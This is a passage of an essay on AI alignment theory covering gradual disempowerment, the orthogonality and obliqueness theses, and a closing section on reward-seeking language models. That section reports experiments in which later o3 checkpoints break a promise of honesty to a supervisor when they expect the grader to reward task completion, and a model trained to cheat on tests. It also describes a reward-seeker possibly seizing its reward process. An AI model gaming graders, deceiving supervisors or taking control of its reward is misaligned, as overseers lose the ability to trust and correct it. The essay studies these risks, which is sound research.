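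### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Two works from 2025 apply this reasoning to AI without assuming that any machine seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for each role, people gradually lose the influence they had from being needed. A company that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that slows down for human judgement may fall behind its rivals. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on shaping the laws that would protect workers. Even if AI systems always do exactly what their operators ask,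 people might permanently lose the ability to steer their own societies.

Drago and Laine (2025) begin *The Intelligence Curse* with the example of oil states. They argue that governments and companies invest in schools, health and infrastructure largely because productive people make them richer, an incentive that will disappear once AI does most of the work. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then automate increasingly senior jobs. Their remedies include spreading AI tools that make individuals more productive and strengthening democratic institutions while people still have leverage.

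The best reply is that people don't have to be productive to be powerful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and have legal claims to their pensions. McGuire and Olson's model allows for this. A majority that earned nothing in the market but still controlled the government would behave like Fnargl towards the machines, taxing them at whatever rate brought in the most revenue and living on the proceeds. People could then be far richer than they are now. On this view, the danger depends on who controls the state, which automation need not change.

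But votes and property also depend on people who enforce them. Alexander points out in *Moldbug Sold Out* that the head of Apple can't keep the shareholders' money because the United States government would stop him, but a government has no such power above it. Shares in an AI company would protect their owners only as long as some state upheld their rights. At present, a leader who wants to ignore an election must persuade many soldiers and police officers to go along, and they may refuse. If machines did their jobs and obeyed whoever held the codes, a leader with the codes would have something very like Moldbug's locked weapons.

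Norway's history suggests that the order of events matters a good deal. Norway had working courts and elections before it had oil money, and used them to decide who would control that money. People who already control their governments may be able to keep that control after they lose their economic leverage, if they also settle who commands the machines that enforce the law. Winning control afterwards would be much harder, because they would have no taxes or labour to withhold.

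## What the essay implies for orthogonality and for how alien AI would be

People could lose control of their societies even if every machine obeyed its owner. Taylor's superintelligence has its own goal, so its danger also depends on which goals a machine could have and which are likely. The speedrunners and mathematicians in Taylor's essay are some evidence about which goals are possible, but much weaker evidence about which are likely.

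### What the human examples show

Capable people pursue arbitrary goals. A speedrunner can spend years taking a few seconds off a record, and the pointlessness of the record doesn't make the runner plan any worse. This fits the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. It also resembles Yudkowsky's example in which aliens pay for paperclips and people work out how to make them because they want the money.

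But the people in both cases have ordinary final goals, such as fun, money or respect. Even a number theorist who loves the subject for its own sake cares about friends and family. The examples show that human intelligence can serve an arbitrary target, but they don't show that someone could build a mind with such a target as its only final goal.

The essay's examples are even weaker evidence about the strong form of orthogonality, which holds that a mind with a given goal is no harder to build than the goal requires. Human groups adopt legible goals more easily than others, but a designer building a single machine doesn't need strangers to agree on its goal, so we can infer little from this about designed minds.

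*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for orthogonality is about theoretical possibility, and shows that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation. The post calls the name a poor choice, and it does seem to mislead people. In an informal poll that a LessWrong commenter quoted in 2026, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship.

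### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor was already asking in 2023 which goals are likely, and her obliqueness thesis, published in 2024, goes further. It holds that an agent's values tend to change as its intelligence rises, but that this doesn't give all agents the same values. She calls this relationship oblique because it lies between an orthogonal one, in which an agent could grow more intelligent forever and still want the same things, and what the philosopher Nick Land calls a diagonal, in which all sufficiently intelligent agents would end up wanting the same thing. Taylor still thinks that something like a paperclip maximizer could exist, but she rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis because some combinations of mind and goal are much more natural than others.

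One of her arguments is that what an agent wants depends partly on how intelligent it is. Suppose outcomes differ in 20 yes-or-no respects, such as whether it rains and whether a friend is well. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, possible outcomes and about 550 billion pairs to compare. A person could never check all of them for the kind of inconsistency that a money pump exploits, and real outcomes differ in far more than 20 ways. Limited minds therefore rely on shortcuts that sometimes contradict each other. A more intelligent agent can find more of the contradictions, and it has a reason to remove them because they can leave it worse off. But removing them changes what it wants. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it has to give up at least one of these preferences. Taylor thinks this casts some doubt even on the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, since an agent that kept badly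 inconsistent preferences might be unable to become very intelligent.

The argument works best against muddled goals, but ranking outcomes by their number of paperclips is consistent from the start. A machine with this goal may at first be bad at predicting how many paperclips a plan will yield, but better predictions would improve its plans without changing the ranking.

Taylor doubts that predictions and values separate so cleanly. Choices depend on probability multiplied by utility, so an observer can explain the same choices by different combinations of the two. Suppose a farmer thinks rain and drought are equally likely. One crop is worth 4 to him if it rains and nothing in a drought, and another is worth 3 in a drought and nothing if it rains, so their expected utilities are 2 and 1.5. A second farmer thinks the chance of rain is 80 percent but values the same harvests at 2.5 and 7.5.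 Her expected utilities are also 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 and 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, so she plants the same crop. Yudkowsky's alien example relies on the same equivalence, since workers who believe the aliens will pay for paperclips behave like agents who simply want paperclips. More intelligent workers would revise their beliefs about what the aliens will pay for, and Taylor infers that whatever functions as a goal would change too. A defender of the strong form can answer that a machine which just wants paperclips has no such belief about aliens to revise.

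Her argument from ontology is harder to answer. An ontology is an agent's account of what exists, and the agent has to state its goals in those terms. A bacterium can't want paperclips because it has no concept of a paperclip. A person has the concept, and it works well enough for office use. A far more intelligent agent might describe the world in terms of a deeper physics, in which there is no sharp boundary between paperclips and other arrangements of steel. It would have to decide whether to count a paperclip that is only a few atoms wide, or one too soft to hold paper. Even the total might be ill-defined. Suppose the agent wants to maximize the number of paperclips that exist at the same moment. According to relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so the agent has no single number to maximize.

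Taylor points out that new physics has tended to contradict parts of the old picture of the world. An agent could translate its goal intact if the new picture only added detail, but when the pictures conflict, every translation distorts something, and choosing between distortions partly means choosing a new goal. She therefore expects paperclips to matter most at about human-level intelligence and to seem less natural as a goal above it. She says a satisfactory method of translation would change her mind, but she hasn't seen one.

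The change won't necessarily benefit people. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of an agent that tries in good faith to keep making diamonds as it gets smarter. It will have to rethink what a diamond is, but it can still pursue a similar goal, and agents that start with different goals can still do very different things with the universe.

Taylor guesses very roughly that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. One reader suggested 60 degrees. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, replied that alignment matters as much as before, as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those match ours.

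Taylor disagreed. She thinks people have less influence over a superintelligence's values than this assumes, and that aligning one with existing human values is probably impossible, because those values would not survive the translation. She would rather think about the next modest increases in intelligence than try to secure the whole future. This is a bigger change than the one about orthogonality, since the 2023 essay concluded that a superintelligent AI would need goals that match human values directly. Dai answered that the failure to find a good translation so far is weak evidence that none exists, and he wanted to keep the option open. That seems the safer position, because even if intelligence settles most of what a mind will want, the rest could decide whether it leaves any room for people.

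### The argument from competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted in April 2026 by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, agrees with Land more than Taylor does. Lumpenspace grants that paperclip maximizers are possible and that a superintelligence may not care whether people survive, but expects that among agents that improve themselves and compete, the winners will want more intelligence for its own sake, because intelligence, unlike a claw, helps in every environment.

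Suppose two machines can each grow by 10 percent a year, but one uses a tenth of its growth to make paperclips and so grows by 9 percent. After a century, the other is about 2.5 times as large. One objection, from instrumental convergence, is that a patient maximizer would make no paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. Taylor accepts this but argues that the machine would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into each new picture of the world and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. These disadvantages seem too small to decide which machine wins. The machine needs to settle what counts as a paperclip only when its understanding of physics changes, and it could put even that off until it had won.

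Lock-in is a strong objection, as lumpenspace concedes. A machine with a silly goal might need to win only once, after which it could suppress all competitors. lumpenspace answers that the machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for surprises. This is probably true, but a machine can need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake.

Taylor agreed in the comments with the basic idea that intelligent agents tend to have different goals from unintelligent ones, and that it makes sense to call some goals smarter than others. She agreed only in part, because the obliqueness thesis denies that all values converge on intelligence or anything else.

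Another commenter thought the essay misread the orthogonality thesis. On this reading, both forms of the thesis are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and it is trivially true that competition produces some goals more often than others. This seems right about the definitions. But today's developers lack that understanding and can't choose exactly which goals the models they train will have, so the thesis, read this way, does little to predict those goals.

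Another objection was that thinking uses energy, so a simple machine that copies itself quickly can beat a cleverer one that uses more energy on thought than it gains from it. In the extreme case, space might fill with locust-like probes just intelligent enough to spread and consume. Defenders of the essay replied that intelligence also helps to gain resources, as humans have shown. *orthogonality is expensive*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to take the objection seriously. An agent with one purpose need not learn features of the world irrelevant to that purpose, so a specialist can need far fewer resources than a fully general mind.

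Taylor also finds it odd that a machine could be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that the machine would notice but not care, just as people keep their values despite knowing that they are accidents of evolution.

None of this counts against the weak form, which lumpenspace fully accepts. The strong form is more doubtful, mainly because of the argument from ontology, but nobody in this debate has shown that an ideal designer would find a paperclip maximizer especially hard to build. Neither form helps much in forecasting what training and competition will produce.

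### How alien a trained goal would be

Taylor's essay makes the paperclip maximizer look less strange. People already live among single-minded institutions, though none so far has been able to do without people. On this view, an AI could be dangerous because of its power even if its goal were no stranger than a speedrunner's.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also expect the goal to be alien. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what those systems come to want. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to drift at least as far from what its developers intended. Taylor starts from the same gap between inclusive fitness and human desires, but her examples of the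 result seem familiar partly because we are human, so they are weak evidence that a different training process would also produce goals we recognise.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2025 that language models, at least, are unlike paperclip maximizers. One explanation, from Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that models absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing. Heylighen adds that no intelligence could work without values, because any real situation involves too many possible actions and consequences to examine, and values direct attention to the relevant ones. This shows that a capable mind needs some sense of relevance, but that sense need not be human. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could learn to attend to steel prices and ignore details that don't affect paperclip production.

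Current models seem fairly familiar. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most large language models are pretty well aligned. He finds it "a pretty close call" to choose between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want. He remains very worried about future systems.

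The comparison assumes that humans would still find each other's values acceptable after such reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). If a small difference in values is enough to make a strongly optimized universe worthless to us, then the small differences between people might be enough too. Suppose one person thinks pleasure matters most and another thinks achievement does. Both might build a park and a library if they had a town's budget, but if each had a galaxy, one might fill it with blissful minds and the other with striving ones, and each might see little worth in what the other had made. Carlsmith's question supports Taylor's emphasis on power, since a human with unlimited power might then be nearly as dangerous to other people's values as a machine. It also suggests that being willing to leave room for others may matter more than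 agreeing closely with them.

### Models that seek reward

Experiments on language models now give some direct evidence about what training produces. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to aim for high scores. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

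Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies coding tasks. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the basic measure is:

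R(grader for, other authority against) − R(grader against, other authority for)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the team trained one model to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please.

They then tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

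| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would score well, so its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

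The results come mostly from coding tasks, and they don't show how the released version of o3 behaved. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, but this kind of training evidently doesn't always make a model seek reward.

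Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one task. A trick that works only on that task can earn reward 1,000 times. If the developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one of them gets 10 chances, but working out what the grader rewards may help in all 1,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking won out when training was varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start.

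This is close to Taylor's account of how goals spread among organisms. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) even borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the success of each attempt, and w̄ is the average success. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts involve thinking about the grader, and 70 percent of those succeed, against 50 percent of the others. That gives 28 + 30 = 58 successes. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share that involve thinking about the grader would rise from 40 percent to 28/58, or about 48 percent. In a small simulation, a trait that earned no reward itself still spread when it occurred together with a trait that did. It could not spread if no available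 action showed it, just as Taylor says a desire for inclusive fitness can't become common if mutation never produces it.

Reward resembles a legible human goal because it measures very different tasks on one scale, much as money does for a company. Pursuing it also has useful by-products, since a model usually has to write working code to get a good score. A model that pursues reward is more like a student who studies only to pass exams than like a paperclip maximizer.

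But the student has other reasons to behave well when nobody is marking. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing similar constrains a reward-seeker once the grader is gone, and that in the extreme case it might try to take control of the reward process. Anyone can inspect a speedrunning leaderboard and argue about its rules, whereas a model acts on its own beliefs about the grader and may never state them. Højmark and colleagues' test also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal from modification. That other goal could be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.
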